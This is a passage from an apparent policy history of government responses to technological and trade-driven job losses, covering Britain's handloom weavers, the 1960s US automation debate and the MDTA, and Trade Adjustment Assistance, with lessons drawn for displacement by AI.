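In July 1837 Maxwell asked for a royal commission instead. Thomson argued that it would find nothing new, but the Commons voted for it by 53 to 45, according to Hansard. In December Fielden complained that the government had not sent out a single commissioner. He proposed that Parliament either raise weavers' wages or cut the taxes on what they bought. Thomson wanted to wait for the commission, but Thomas Wakley, a radical MP, warned that its report might take three or four years, according to Hansard. Fielden's proposal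 lost by 73 votes to 11.

Wakley was right. The economist Nassau Senior completed the report in 1841, according to History of Information, a reference site. The commission advised helping weavers leave the trade. *The Industrial Revolution*, by the historian William Cunningham, quotes a commissioner's view that weavers' best friends would "advise and assist" them to move to other work. Parliament set up no national programme to help them move.

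In March 1844, 5,000 inhabitants of Leigh, in Lancashire, petitioned the House of Lords for another inquiry. Lord Dalhousie replied for the government that the remedies the silk weavers had proposed were "beyond the reach of legislative power", in the words of Hansard. But he accepted that some employers made unfair deductions from pay, and promised to consider changing the law on disputes.

The recognition lag was therefore short, at least for the distress itself, but the decision lag never ended. The committee of 1808 accepted that weavers were suffering, and the committee of 1827 accepted that the lost work would not return. MPs never agreed on how many people were affected, and estimates in the debates of 1834 and 1835 ranged from 80,000 to a million. Few disputed that the suffering was severe.

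### Whether Parliament refused or could not help

Many of the weavers' supporters thought Parliament knew what was happening and chose not to act. Maxwell pointed out that weavers were "not directly represented" in the Commons. Acemoglu and Johnson note that fewer than 10% of British men could vote before 1832, and that workers had no legal right to bargain collectively. The Corn Laws protected landowners by keeping grain prices high, and one MP asked why the House would set a minimum price for corn but not for labour.

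Economic doctrine also mattered, and it had hardened against minimum wages by 1808. Cunningham contrasts that year's hostile debate with one in 1795, when a minimum wage bill passed its second reading unopposed. In Scotland, weavers went to court and got certain rates recognized as legal, but magistrates would not enforce them. This suggests that a lack of legislation was not the only obstacle.

Others argue that no wage law could have saved the trade. John Bowring, an MP with many weavers among his constituents, made this case in the most detail in 1835. He argued that if the law set the pay for a piece of work at 10s, a starving weaver who could find work only at 9s would take it. Bowring also described Spitalfields, in London, where the law had once fixed silk weavers' pay. Some work there cost 2s 6d a piece more than in Kidderminster, and much of the trade left. But Rose had told the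 Commons in 1809 that the silk rules worked well, so the evidence from Spitalfields was less one-sided than Bowring suggested.

Allen's research supports Bowring's main point that more expensive hand weaving would have encouraged employers to buy machines. In Allen's model, weavers' high pay in the early 1800s let a power loom compete at only 33 passes a minute. If weavers had earned 70% of a building labourer's wage, as they did around 1770, the loom would have needed about 70 passes a minute to compete. In Ulster, wages were so low that linen weavers still worked by hand in the 1840s, although power looms for cotton could weave linen with minor changes. After the famine reduced the population and wages rose, manufacturers brought in the machines.

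A minimum wage would therefore probably have helped for a while those weavers who kept their work, and pushed the others out sooner. Parliament had good reason to reject it, but that does not explain why it offered so little else. Thomson's complaint in 1837 that nobody had proposed a specific remedy was unfair, because a parliamentary committee had ten years earlier proposed paying weavers to emigrate.

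### Relief, help to move and the Factory Act

Parishes gave the poor some income relief, paid for by a local property tax, but this works badly when a trade that employs much of a district declines. The emigration committee found local funds nearly exhausted in many places, and some of the poorer taxpayers had begun to need relief themselves. In 1837 Fielden cited a township near Colne where 1,400 people were living on 13½d a head each week, including parish relief.

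Parliament could have paid for more help. In the 1835 debate an MP named Gillon pointed out that it had voted £20 million to West Indian slave-owners when it abolished slavery, and suggested the same sum for the weavers. At the emigration committee's price of about £62 a family, resettling all 188,000 cotton weavers of 1835 would have cost less than £12 million, even if each had headed a separate family. Paying each of them an extra 5s a week would have cost about £2.4 million a year. These sums are rough, since emigration on that scale would surely have raised the price, and a permanent supplement would have encouraged people to stay in a dying trade. But the slave-owners' compensation shows that the government could find sums this large when Parliament wanted it to.

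Helping weavers into other jobs at home was harder, especially early on. In 1820 cotton factories employed only about 11,000 people in weaving, many of them women and children. By 1833 they employed 75,000. Some weavers also disliked factory discipline and, in Cunningham's account, gave up their independence very reluctantly.

Some evidence suggests that such help worked where local authorities tried it. In one cloth-making district in the west of England, road building and allotments of land moved many weavers into permanent outdoor work. The government also knew how to place people in factories. Charles Hindley, an MP from the cotton districts, complained in 1837 that officials were arranging factory contracts for farm labourers while weavers applied for the same kind of work without success. Bowring had already argued that weavers should get factory jobs because they were half-trained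 for them.

Parliament could act quickly for other workers, as it did with the Factory Act of 1833. The Act banned most textile mills from employing children under nine, limited the hours of older children and teenagers, and created an inspectorate to enforce the rules. A royal commission began investigating in April 1833, and the Act became law in August. The weavers' commission took four years and led to no comparable law.

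Factory children had no votes either, so the weavers' lack of a vote cannot fully explain their treatment. The doctrine that adults should bargain freely over their pay probably explains more, since MPs who held it could still accept that an eight-year-old was in no position to bargain. Inspectors could also visit mills much more easily than cottages scattered across almost every county. But the Act set working conditions in a growing industry, which is easier than replacing workers' income in a shrinking one.

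### Acemoglu and Johnson on Ricardo and the weavers

Acemoglu and Johnson use the episode to explain why David Ricardo, a founder of modern economics, changed his mind about machines. Ricardo told the Commons in 1819 that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour. In 1821 he added a chapter to his main book saying that his opinion had changed considerably. They think the weavers' distress probably persuaded him, since he had rejected the argument that machinery could reduce the demand for labour when the economist John Barton put it to him in 1817. They acknowledge that nobody has identified when he changed his mind.

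Acemoglu and Johnson conclude that automation does not raise wages by itself. It must also create new tasks for people, or other work must expand enough to employ those it displaces, and workers need enough bargaining power to claim a share of the gains. When machines replaced hand spinners, many could move into weaving, which was expanding, but weavers had no such trade to move into. Acemoglu and Johnson see the same risk with AI if companies use it mainly to automate jobs and monitor staff, but they think companies could choose instead to use it to give people better information and new kinds of work.

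Acemoglu and Johnson probably attribute too much of the early fall in pay to the power loom, which wove little cloth before 1820. Their argument fits the decades after 1820 better. Cotton factories employed 126,000 people in 1820 and 331,000 in 1850, but factory workers' real wages hardly rose over those 30 years. Acemoglu and Johnson date widely shared prosperity to after about 1850, when a weaver aged 30 in 1806 would have been 74.

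## The American automation scare, 1955 to 1966

In the 1950s American factories were installing machines that corrected their own errors. A sensor checked the work and sent the result back to an earlier stage, and the machine adjusted for wear on its tools. People called this automation, and many expected it to cause mass unemployment. Congress began to investigate while jobs were still plentiful, so this is a case of a government looking ahead.

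A subcommittee under Wright Patman, a Texas congressman, held nine days of hearings on automation in 1955. Company presidents, union leaders and engineers testified about factories, railways, telephone exchanges and offices. According to the Joint Committee on the Economic Report's *Automation and Technological Change* (1955), none of them opposed automation. The subcommittee warned that a recession could make the adjustment much more painful, and urged policymakers to look at least three to five years ahead. It also thought that middle-aged workers whose skills became obsolete had "every right to expect" help with retraining or moving.

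Congress held further hearings in 1960. Kremen reports in *MDTA*, a history of the training law that followed, that witnesses from industry and government did not expect lasting harm, though some conceded that workers might suffer in the short run. Walter Buckingham, of the Georgia Institute of Technology, said that the displaced worker "is not fired. He is the one who is not hired." Much of the present dispute about AI and young workers also concerns reduced hiring rather than layoffs.

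### Why unemployment stayed high

By 1960 some statistics supported the worry. After each recession, unemployment fell but stayed above its previous low. The low was 2.9% in 1953, 4.3% in 1957 and 5.0% in June 1959. After another recession, unemployment reached 7.1% in May 1961, according to the Conversable Economist, an economics blog. The share of unemployed people out of work for at least 27 weeks rose from 7% in 1947 to 11% in 1960.

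Economists disagreed about the cause of unemployment. One group blamed weak demand, meaning that consumers, firms and the government together were spending too little to keep everyone employed. The other group, the structuralists, thought jobs were changing faster than workers could adapt, so the unemployed had the wrong skills or lived in the wrong places.

These views led to different predictions about a tax cut. If weak demand was causing unemployment, a cut would put people back to work, including those with little education. If the cause was a lack of skills, employers would compete for the few qualified workers, prices would rise, and the unskilled would stay unemployed.

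The structuralists had more influence in Congress at first. A special Senate committee heard evidence in 12 states and in March 1960 recommended a national training programme. John F. Kennedy's economic advisers mostly favoured raising demand. The government did both, with a training law in 1962 and a tax cut in 1964.

### The Manpower Development and Training Act

Retraining appealed to both parties. Liberals saw it as a way to rescue people from unemployment, and conservatives saw it as a way to get them off benefits. Pennsylvania had also shown that retraining could work at some scale. The state had run courses for the unemployed since 1952, and 28,000 people took part in 1958 alone.

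Kennedy asked Congress for a national training programme in May 1961, in the speech that also proposed landing a man on the moon. The Senate passed the bill in August by 60 votes to 31, and the House passed it the following February by 354 to 62. Kennedy signed the Manpower Development and Training Act on 15 March 1962, less than ten months after he had sent the bill to Congress. It passed in that time despite a long fight over whether the Labor Department or the vocational schools would control the teaching, in which the schools won most of what they wanted.

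The programme worked as follows:

1. The Labor Department identified occupations that were short of workers and selected unemployed people to train for them.
2. Vocational schools taught most of the courses, and some employers trained people on the job.
3. Heads of families with work experience could receive a living allowance for up to 52 weeks.
4. The US Employment Service, a national network of job offices, helped trainees choose an occupation and find work.

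In his *Statement by the President Upon Signing the Manpower Development and Training Act*, Kennedy (1962) promised training for "hundreds of thousands" of workers. Mullin (2022) reports in *The Many Lives of Federal Job Training* that most men learned blue-collar trades such as welding and car repair, and most women learned clerical work. Few trainees got close to 52 weeks of training. Ginzberg (1996), who chaired the programme's advisory committee, puts the average at 22 weeks in his memoir *MDTA and CETA* and calls that much too short. Almost half the budget went to living allowances.

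The law also did nothing to create jobs. Labor Secretary Arthur Goldberg had wanted to combine training with job creation, but he told Ginzberg that the White House would accept only a training law.

The decision lag was two years if one dates the government's acceptance of the problem from the Senate committee's report of March 1960, and more than six if one dates it from Patman's. The delivery lag was probably under 16 months, because the official count of trainees begins with the fiscal year that ended in June 1963.

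That count comes from GAO, the audit office of Congress, which found that about 6 million people enrolled in the Labor Department's training programmes between fiscal years 1963 and 1971, at a cost of more than $6 billion. The total includes programmes created under laws passed after the 1962 act. Even this broader total averages only about 670,000 people a year. By official estimates, between 4.7 million and 7 million people lost a job permanently or indefinitely in 1964. If every trainee had been a displaced worker, the programmes would have reached at most about one in seven of the people who lost jobs.

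### From displaced workers to the poor

Many of the trainees were not displaced workers. Officials had expected experienced workers with outdated skills, and at first they concentrated on applicants who had worked for at least three years. Within a year, the Labor Department's researchers noticed that many applicants had little education. As unemployment fell below 4% later in the decade, displaced workers with good skills could find jobs without retraining, and the training programme increasingly served people who were not ready for ordinary employment. By its tenth year it also served prisoners, school dropouts and Vietnam War veterans.

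Some politicians had intended part of this from the start. According to Ginzberg, Lyndon Johnson, then vice-president, said he had won over conservative southern senators by telling them that the law would help many poor black southerners support themselves. He said he had promised in return that the administration would not publicise this aim.

By 1966 cost-benefit studies had found that the economic returns from training were large enough to cover its cost. But these studies may have overstated the returns, because people who chose to train, or whom officials selected, might have been more likely to find work even without the training. Ginzberg thought the programmes of these years were poorly evaluated, partly because leading economists took little interest in them.

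Later research on federal training is more mixed. Mullin describes a 2003 survey by the economist Robert LaLonde, who found consistent employment gains for disadvantaged women, discouraging results for disadvantaged young people, and no substantial effect on poverty. LaLonde attributed the last result mainly to the programmes' low spending per person. A 2016 survey found that a successor programme had done more harm than good for displaced workers, the group Congress had passed the original law to help.

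### The commission on automation

Fear of automation continued after the training law passed. McGee's *Confronting Automation* describes a growing "automation panic" in the mid-1960s, when people worried that computers would replace secretaries and even managers. In August 1964 Congress created the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress to study the next ten years.

The commission's 14 members included union leaders, company heads, the civil rights leader Whitney Young and the economist Robert Solow. When one member died in 1965, Thomas Watson Jr. of IBM replaced him. Watson took part in the discussions but dissociated himself from every recommendation involving computers, because IBM made and sold them. AI developers who advise governments today could reasonably do the same for recommendations involving AI.

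The National Commission on Technology, Automation and Economic Progress published its report, *Technology and the American Economy*, in February 1966. The commission concluded that technology "eliminates jobs, not work" and had not caused the high unemployment after 1953. Technology partly determined which workers lost their jobs, but total demand largely determined how many people were unemployed and for how long.

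The reasoning rests on simple arithmetic. If each worker produces more every year and the number of people who want jobs also grows, then output has to grow fast enough to keep them all employed. A fall in working hours makes this a little easier. So, to keep unemployment steady:

required growth in output = growth in output per hour + growth in the labour force − fall in hours

The commission expected output per hour to grow by 2.8% a year in the late 1960s and the labour force by 1.9%. Hours per worker had been falling by 0.3 to 0.4% a year. The economy therefore had to grow by about 4.3 or 4.4% a year just to stop unemployment from rising. It had seldom grown faster than 3.5% for long. At that rate, unemployment would have risen by almost a percentage point a year, even without any sudden advance in automation.

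Output per hour in the private economy had grown 3.2% a year since the war, compared with 2% in the previous 35 years. The commission accepted that this was a substantial increase but found no sharp break. If the economy had grown 0.4 percentage points a year faster between 1953 and 1960, unemployment would not have risen.

### Why the alarm was false

By the time the commission reported, falling unemployment had largely settled the dispute. Its chairman, Howard Bowen, noted that the rate had dropped from 5.4% to about 4% since the government began cutting taxes in early 1964. Unemployment also fell most among the least educated, the group for whom the structuralists would have expected the smallest gains. During 1965, it fell from 7.6% to 5.9% among people with eight years of schooling or less, from 4.8% to 4.1% among those who had only finished high school, and from 1.5% to 1.4% among college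 graduates.

Spending on the Vietnam War also helped reduce unemployment, which weakens the claim that tax cuts alone would have been enough. But military spending also raises demand, so its effect gives little support to the theory that the unemployed lacked the skills to work.

Congress was therefore right that unemployment was too high but mostly wrong about the cause. It did not pass the tax cut, the measure that helped most, until two years after the training law.

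Not everyone accepted the commission's reassurance. The commission's union members thought the report lacked urgency. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books objected in December 1966 that the commission ignored the risk that extra spending could raise wages and prices instead of employment. This was a good objection, because inflation made it much harder for governments in the 1970s to fight unemployment by spending more.

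The same reviewer compared workers to horses. The number of horses in the United States grew until 1910, when it reached about 20 million. A commission on horse employment in 1907 could have pointed to decades of steady growth and predicted more, just before cars, trucks and tractors took over the work. Extra government spending would not have saved the horses' jobs.

The analogy shows that past growth in employment cannot guarantee future growth, but it is not evidence that growth was about to end in 1966. The commission had made no forecast beyond ten years. The mass unemployment that people feared from automation did not come, which makes this one of the clearest false alarms about technology and jobs. But the evidence against the alarm was that employers hired more people when demand rose, and higher demand would not have the same effect if machines could do the new work as cheaply as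 people.

### What became of the recommendations

Although the commission thought the danger exaggerated, it wanted the government to act as employer of last resort, starting with $2 billion for about 500,000 public jobs. The jobs would go to people whom employers passed over even in good times. The commission pictured the unemployed as a queue, with those most attractive to employers at the front. Training can move one person forward, but someone else moves back if the number of jobs stays the same.

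Nothing on this scale happened for about five years. Richard Nixon vetoed a bill that included public jobs, then accepted 200,000 of them in the early 1970s as unemployment rose and soldiers came home from Vietnam. A 1973 law replaced the training act and made public jobs a larger part of federal policy, and Jimmy Carter's administration planned for 750,000. By then critics complained that local governments were using the money to pay staff they would have employed anyway. Congress tightened the rules in 1978 and ended many of the public jobs programmes in 1982, and the government never guaranteed work to everyone who wanted it.

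The commission also called for a floor under family incomes and asked Congress to study a negative income tax, under which the Treasury would pay families whose income fell below a set level. The payments would cost from $2 billion to more than $20 billion a year. Nixon proposed a minimum income for families with children in 1969, but the Senate never adopted it. In 1996 Congress moved in the other direction, attaching work conditions to cash assistance for poor families.

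The third main proposal was a national computer system to match people with jobs. Employers would have searched records of every job seeker from terminals in their own offices, and job seekers would have searched vacancies through an employment office, a union or an agency. The commission judged this technically feasible in 1966, and California had already experimented with something similar. The Labor Department eventually ran a national online listing, America's Job Bank, from 1995 to 2007. The commission also wanted the federal government to take over the state employment offices, but the states still run them.

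It had somewhat more success with unemployment insurance. In June 1965 its members wrote to congressional leaders asking for higher benefits, longer payments and a permanent federal programme for the long-term unemployed. At the time, benefits averaged only about 35% of former earnings, compared with more than half in most of the European countries it had studied. The automatic trigger for longer benefits, which had the weaknesses already described, followed in 1970.

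### Coal towns and farms

National demand did much less for places that had lost their main industry. Coal mining employment fell by 46% between 1947 and 1954, as mines bought better machines and customers switched to oil and gas. Many mining towns in Pennsylvania and West Virginia had few other employers, so shopkeepers suffered along with the miners. Bowen wrote in an introduction to the commission's report that Appalachia, the mountain region containing much of this coalfield, "is evidence of our failure to cope with it."

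Farming lost even more workers. The number of farmers and farmworkers fell from 8.2 million in 1947 to 4.8 million in 1964. Many of those who left had little schooling and faced racial discrimination in the cities, and the commission concluded that too many had exchanged rural poverty for an urban ghetto. Unemployment among non-white workers in 1964 was 9.8%, about twice the rate for white workers.

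In July 1955, Senator Paul Douglas of Illinois, whose state had failing coal districts, introduced a bill to help areas in economic decline. Congress passed versions of it in 1958 and 1960, but Dwight Eisenhower vetoed both, objecting to the cost and to federal interference in local affairs. Kennedy signed the Area Redevelopment Act in May 1961, almost six years after Douglas's first bill and seven years after the steepest losses in coal. The act mainly offered money to attract employers and improve public facilities, and Kremen judges that it could not reach most of the unemployed.

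The obvious alternative was to help people leave, but a Senate committee removed relocation payments from the 1962 training bill. Congress approved relocation help that year for workers displaced by imports, under a separate trade programme, and in 1963 let the Labor Department test relocation grants and loans for other workers. The commission wanted to make this help permanent, but warned that fear of the unknown probably kept more people in declining areas than the cost of moving did. It also warned that some families would need help with losses on houses they sold in towns where jobs were disappearing.

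## Trade Adjustment Assistance in the United States, 1962 to 2022

In 1962, the year it passed the training law, Congress also created Trade Adjustment Assistance, which offered income support, retraining and relocation money to workers who lost their jobs because of imports. Unlike the handloom weavers, who never got such a law, American factory workers had one decades before their worst job losses. The programme accepted new applicants for 60 years, and economists have studied it more than most attempts to help people displaced by a specific cause.

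### The bargain of 1962

Lower tariffs tend to help most people a little, through cheaper goods, and hurt a few people badly. In 1939 the economist Nicholas Kaldor pointed out that a government could tax the winners, compensate the losers and leave nobody poorer. David McDonald, president of the United Steelworkers, proposed an American version in 1954 as a member of a commission on trade policy. The commission rejected it 16 to 1, according to *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (Leibenluft, 2026). John F. Kennedy, then a new senator, introduced a bill with a similar plan.

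President Kennedy wanted to cut tariffs and needed union support. Unions would accept freer trade, and in return the government would help the people displaced by it. *Trade Adjustment Assistance Under the U.S. Trade Act of 1974* (1980) lists the programme's aims as easing workers' transition, compensating them, and helping to "bleed political pressure for protectionism".

The benefits were generous for workers who could get them. Combined with unemployment insurance, they could replace up to 75% of a worker's former wage for a year, with another 26 weeks for people in training. But workers had to prove that a trade agreement had caused imports to rise, and that those imports were the major cause of their job loss. A shoemaker whose factory closed would have had to show that a tariff cut had increased shoe imports, and that those imports did more to close the factory than old machinery or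 a change in fashion.

The Tariff Commission, which ruled on applications, interpreted this strict test even more strictly, and the White House did little to stop this. In more than six years the commission received 26 applications and approved none. The first approvals came in November 1969. Congress had acted before the harm occurred, so there was no recognition lag or decision lag, but the delivery lag was about seven years.

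### How a worker qualified

Later laws loosened the test. By the mid-2000s the procedure had five steps, as Hyman (2018), in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*, and D'Amico and Schochet (2012), in *The Evaluation of the Trade Adjustment Assistance Program*, describe it:

1. A group of at least three workers, their employer, their union or a state job centre sent a petition to the Labor Department within a year of the layoffs.
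2. An investigator in Washington decided whether imports had reduced the firm's sales or the firm had moved production abroad. From 2002, suppliers and customers of such firms could also qualify.
3. An approved petition covered everyone who lost a job at that plant over a period of about three years, whoever had filed it.
4. State officials obtained a list of names from the employer and wrote to the workers.
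5. Each worker applied individually. To keep receiving payments after ordinary unemployment insurance ran out, most had to enrol in full-time training or obtain a waiver.

Covering a whole plant with one petition saved a lot of paperwork, but no one at the plant qualified unless someone filed, however clear the case. Investigators also had to separate the effect of imports from that of new machinery, which often arrived at the same time. From 1974 to 2016 the department received petitions covering an estimated 8.2 million workers and approved about 63% of those workers. Even among the eligible workers in D'Amico and Schochet's sample, only about half received a significant benefit.

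### Expansion, cuts and expiry

The number of people the programme reached depended heavily on Congress and the officials in charge. Most of the figures in this table come from Leibenluft.

| Year | Change | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 1962 | Congress creates the programme | No approvals until November 1969 |
| 1974 | Easier test, higher benefits, decisions due within 60 days | 1.3 million workers certified from 1975 to 1981 |
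| 1981 | Lower payments and stricter decisions | Approval rate falls from 81% in 1980 to below 15% |
| 2002 | Help for suppliers' workers, a health insurance tax credit, a wage insurance pilot | About 130,000 workers covered a year from 2004 to 2006 |
| 2009 | Service workers become eligible, longer payments during training, permanent wage insurance | About 280,000 workers certified in fiscal year 2010 |
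| 2022 | Congress lets the programme lapse | No new workers admitted |

The easier rules of 1974 brought many more people into the programme, but help still came late. Some union leaders called the programme "burial insurance". GAO's *Worker Adjustment Assistance Under the Trade Act of 1974* (1978) found that payments to New England workers were usually late and often inaccurate, and that workers rarely used the employment services.

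Conservatives had a different complaint. In *Trade Adjustment Assistance*, published in the Cato Institute's journal, James Dorn argued that workers in heavily unionised industries, particularly the car industry, used the money mainly as income support during temporary layoffs. Workers who expect their factory to reopen have little reason to retrain. The criticism was fair for the late 1970s, but the Reagan administration's remedy also shut out people whose jobs were gone for good. Far fewer workers applied after 1981, and one expert thought many believed the government had abolished the programme.

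Congress tended to improve the programme when a president needed votes for trade deals, as in 1974 and 2002, so it became hard to renew once both parties, which had earlier wanted such deals, turned against them. It lapsed in June 2022, and since then only workers with previously approved petitions have continued to receive benefits, according to Dunn, a law student writing for the OnLabor blog. Several current proposals on AI are nevertheless modelled on it.

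### The China shock

China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, and its exports to the United States surged. Economists call the surge, and the job losses it caused, the China shock. Manufacturing employment in the United States had fluctuated around 18 million since 1965, but it fell by about 6 million between 2000 and 2016. Imports from China were only one cause. The economists David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson estimate that they eliminated as many as 2 million jobs in the early to mid-2000s.

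Leibenluft compares this with the programme's record from 2004 to 2006, when it covered roughly 130,000 workers a year, of whom fewer than 50,000 started training. The gap is smaller than it looks, because the 2 million is a total over eight years and the 130,000 is an annual figure. If the losses had been spread evenly, they would have come to 250,000 a year, about twice the number of workers covered. If half of the covered workers received significant help, the programme would have reached about a quarter of the displaced. Even that estimate is too high, because the 130,000 included people displaced by imports from other countries.

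Many workers who did not receive trade assistance relied on other programmes. Hyman notes that workers exposed to Chinese competition turned to disability insurance instead. Job losses were concentrated in particular places, and the new jobs often went to other people in other towns, so national totals understate the damage. The sociologist Monica Prasad points out in the Niskanen Center's *We know how to prepare for the AI shock* that the country lost 7 million manufacturing jobs between 1979 and 2019 while gaining 60 million jobs overall.

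Economists were slow to see this. Imports from low-wage countries were too small before the 1990s to have much measurable effect, and they assumed, in standard trade models, that displaced workers would quickly move to growing industries or receive compensation. The papers that changed many economists' minds appeared in 2013, 2014 and 2016. By 2013, China had been in the World Trade Organization for 12 years, and Congress had already expanded the program in 2002 and 2009.

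Congress expanded the programme twice without waiting for the research. Earlier evidence might have persuaded it to do more, or persuaded the government to use its special safeguards against surges in Chinese imports. But the period after 2013 gives little support to the idea that politicians had merely lacked information. The evidence was strong and widely known by then, and Congress still let the programme lapse in 2022.

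### What retraining did for workers

The research firm Mathematica carried out the best-known evaluation with Social Policy Research Associates for the Labor Department, and the results were discouraging. In *Estimated Impacts for Participants in the Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) Program*, Schochet, D'Amico and colleagues (2012) studied workers from 26 states who lost their jobs in 2005 and 2006. They matched participants with ineligible unemployed manufacturing workers from similar areas by age, schooling, previous pay and many other characteristics, and followed both groups for four years.

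Participants spent an average of 49 weeks in education and training, compared with 6 weeks for the others. Yet in the fourth year, participants earned about $3,300 less. Younger participants had caught up by then, but older ones had not. Only 37% of trainees who had a job in the fourth year worked in the occupation they had trained for.

Dolfin and Schochet (2012), in *The Benefits and Costs of the Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) Program*, estimated from these results a net loss to society of $53,802 per participant. Participants bore $26,837 of it, because their lost earnings exceeded the extra benefits they received. The rest of society bore $26,965, a little over half of it in programme costs. For participants to gain overall, they would have had to earn at least $2,124 a year more than the comparison group from the fifth year until retirement.

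The calculation excludes any gain from making freer trade politically possible. Dolfin and Schochet thought the programme would be worth its cost if it helped even modestly to pass trade deals, but nobody can measure that contribution with much confidence.

Hyman approached the question differently and found that the programme raised earnings. The study relies on the fact that some Labor Department investigators approved many more petitions than others. Two groups of similar workers from the same industry could therefore have different chances of getting help simply because of who handled their case. The method works as follows:

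1. Measure each investigator's leniency by the share of their other cases that they approved.
2. Adjust for the investigator's experience and industry specialisms, since the department partly assigned cases on that basis.
3. Check that workers whose cases went to lenient and strict investigators had similar earnings before the layoffs.
4. Use differences in leniency to estimate the effect of approval on later earnings.

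Hyman used census records on about 300,000 workers and found that approved workers gave up roughly $10,000 in earnings while they trained, but had earned about $50,000 more in total after ten years. About a third of the gain came from higher wages and the rest from more time in work. In areas with high unemployment, approved workers were also more likely to move to another local labour market or change industry.

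### Why the two studies disagree

Mathematica's four-year study period cannot be the whole explanation, even though it is short for a programme that keeps many people out of work for one or two of those years. In Hyman's data, the gains began soon after training ended, well within four years.

The recession of 2007 to 2009 probably matters more. About half of the trainees in Mathematica's study finished their courses after it had begun. The Heritage Foundation's *Trade Adjustment Assistance*, which argued for letting the programme expire, quotes the evaluators' view that the recession probably reduced both groups' earnings. That is true, but workers in the comparison group were more likely to have found jobs before the downturn, while many trainees had to look for their first new job during it.

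The comparison group is another likely reason. People who expect to find work quickly have little reason to sign up for a long course, so participants may have had worse job prospects than the people Mathematica matched them with, even if they were similar in age and previous pay. When Dolfin and Schochet compared participants only with people who had used up their unemployment insurance, the loss to society fell by about half, to $27,494. They treat this result as an upper bound on the program's net benefit, since the offer of training may have encouraged people to stay unemployed longer.

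Hyman's method handles this problem better, because workers did not choose their investigator. But its results apply mainly to borderline petitions, where the investigator made a difference, and most of the sample had worked at stand-alone manufacturing plants and earned less than $50,000 a year. The size of the effect is also hard to believe. The estimated gain of $50,000 over ten years is an average over everyone whose petition succeeded, including those who never took part in the program. If half of them took part and the others gained nothing, each participant must have gained about $100,000 over the ten years, on previous pay of about $27,000 a year.

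Approval therefore probably raised earnings, but by less than Hyman estimated. The two studies are also closer on costs than they appear from the headline figures. Hyman put the annual return to society at between 0%, where the programme only just breaks even, and 9.1%, depending on how much the taxes that paid for it damaged the economy.

### Wage insurance

The programme also offered workers aged 50 or over wage insurance as an alternative to retraining. It covered half the difference between their old and new pay for up to two years, usually with a maximum of $10,000 in total. A worker who went from $50,000 a year to $40,000 would receive $5,000 a year. Only people who earned $50,000 or less in the new job qualified.

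Hyman, Kovak and Leive (2024), in *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*, compared people who lost their jobs just before turning 50 with people who lost them just after, because the two groups should be alike in most other respects. Disability insurance also becomes easier to get at 50, so they subtracted the change at age 50 among workers whose petitions had failed. Their data covered 76,500 workers at about 1,000 firms.

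Eligibility for wage insurance raised the chance of having a job by 8 to 17 percentage points over the first two years. This effect disappeared after four years, but by then eligible workers had earned over $18,000 more, not counting the insurance payments, mostly because they went back to work sooner. The government recovered more through taxes and lower unemployment payments than the insurance cost.

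This is the most encouraging result in the research on the programme, and the study's design is strong. The study compares wage insurance with the ordinary package of training and income support, which workers just under 50 could still use, so it does not show what would happen to people who had neither. *Wage Insurance and Labor Market Trajectories* (Hyman, Kovak and colleagues, 2021), an earlier study of Virginia, suggests that wage insurance and training may have similar long-run effects. Wage insurance also did not make people more likely to change industry, which some of its supporters had hoped it would.

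Minor rules seem to have greatly affected take-up. The American pilot required people to find work within 26 weeks, and few received a payment. Canada's trial had a similar deadline, and Germany required people to apply before they started a new job. These rules may explain why those schemes produced weaker results. Even after the United States dropped its deadline in 2009, only a little over 30,000 people received payments in the next 12 years.

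### Effects on votes

Kennedy's bargain was partly political, and Leibenluft describes three studies suggesting that the help reduced opposition to trade. Yotam Margalit found that in the 2004 presidential election, voters punished the party in power more for job losses caused by foreign competition than for other job losses. The effect was larger where the government had refused help to more of the workers who applied.

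Sung Eun Kim and Krzysztof Pelc found in 25 years of data that counties where more petitions for assistance succeeded later made fewer requests for protection from imports. Failed petitions had no such effect. Melinda Ritchie and Hye Young You found that Donald Trump did slightly worse in both the 2016 Republican primary and the general election in counties where the government had approved more petitions.

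Counties with many approvals may differ from others in ways that also affect how people vote. Margalit tested and rejected one obvious possibility, that officials had turned down more petitions in areas that already leaned towards the Democrats. All three studies found effects in the same direction, though the effect on Trump's vote was modest. Denying help seems to have lost votes for whichever party was in power years later, so the people running the programme had little reason to avoid it.

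### Too few people, too late, with doubtful training

Critics often describe the programme as one failure, but it had three separate problems with different remedies.

The first problem was coverage, which better courses would not have fixed. Until 2009 the law excluded most service workers, and every case required a petition and a finding about what had caused the job losses. Leibenluft argues that officials put more effort into screening out ineligible workers than into enrolling eligible ones. Annual spending stayed below $1 billion from 2009 to 2022, even though the average cost per participant was about $27,000 ($9.2 billion for 341,311 people).

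Many workers who received Trade Adjustment Assistance waited months or years for it after losing their jobs. In Mathematica's sample, participation peaked only in the third quarter after people claimed unemployment insurance. Workers who started training sooner did better, although they may also have been more motivated. Aid to whole communities was even slower. A fund for places that lost jobs under the North American trade agreement took more than three years to start paying out, and it received a total of less than $45 million.

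The quality of the training is harder to judge. From 2001 to 2007, the jobs workers most commonly trained for included computer operator, office clerk, transcribing-machine operator, medical assistant and nursing aide. Some of the office jobs already had poor prospects. Many men's clothing workers trained as sewing-machine operators, which kept them in a declining industry.

Hyman found that the annual gain in earnings disappeared within ten years, except in states where training lasted longer, and suggests that the skills became obsolete. D'Amico and Schochet found no link between the length of training and later success, but their four years of data would have missed skills that lost their value slowly. Obsolescence would be a harder problem for a programme that trains people displaced by AI, because officials would have to choose occupations that AI will not also change soon.

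### Helping everyone who loses a job

Many people conclude from this record that governments should help all workers who lose their jobs, whatever the cause. Investigators would not have to decide why a factory closed, so help could arrive sooner and reach more people. A universal programme would also be fairer. Leibenluft points out that it would be perverse to give someone who loses a well-paid job to AI much more help than a low-wage worker whose employer went bankrupt.

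The case is even stronger for AI than for imports, because customs records show which goods enter the country, but no comparable record shows which tasks a firm has automated with software.

The Century Foundation, a think tank, has proposed a compromise that would extend trade assistance to people displaced by technology or by major changes in government policy. The Labor Department would maintain a list of occupations affected by automation. The list would simplify eligibility decisions for workers in those occupations, but officials would have to keep it up to date, and other workers would still need to prove they qualify.

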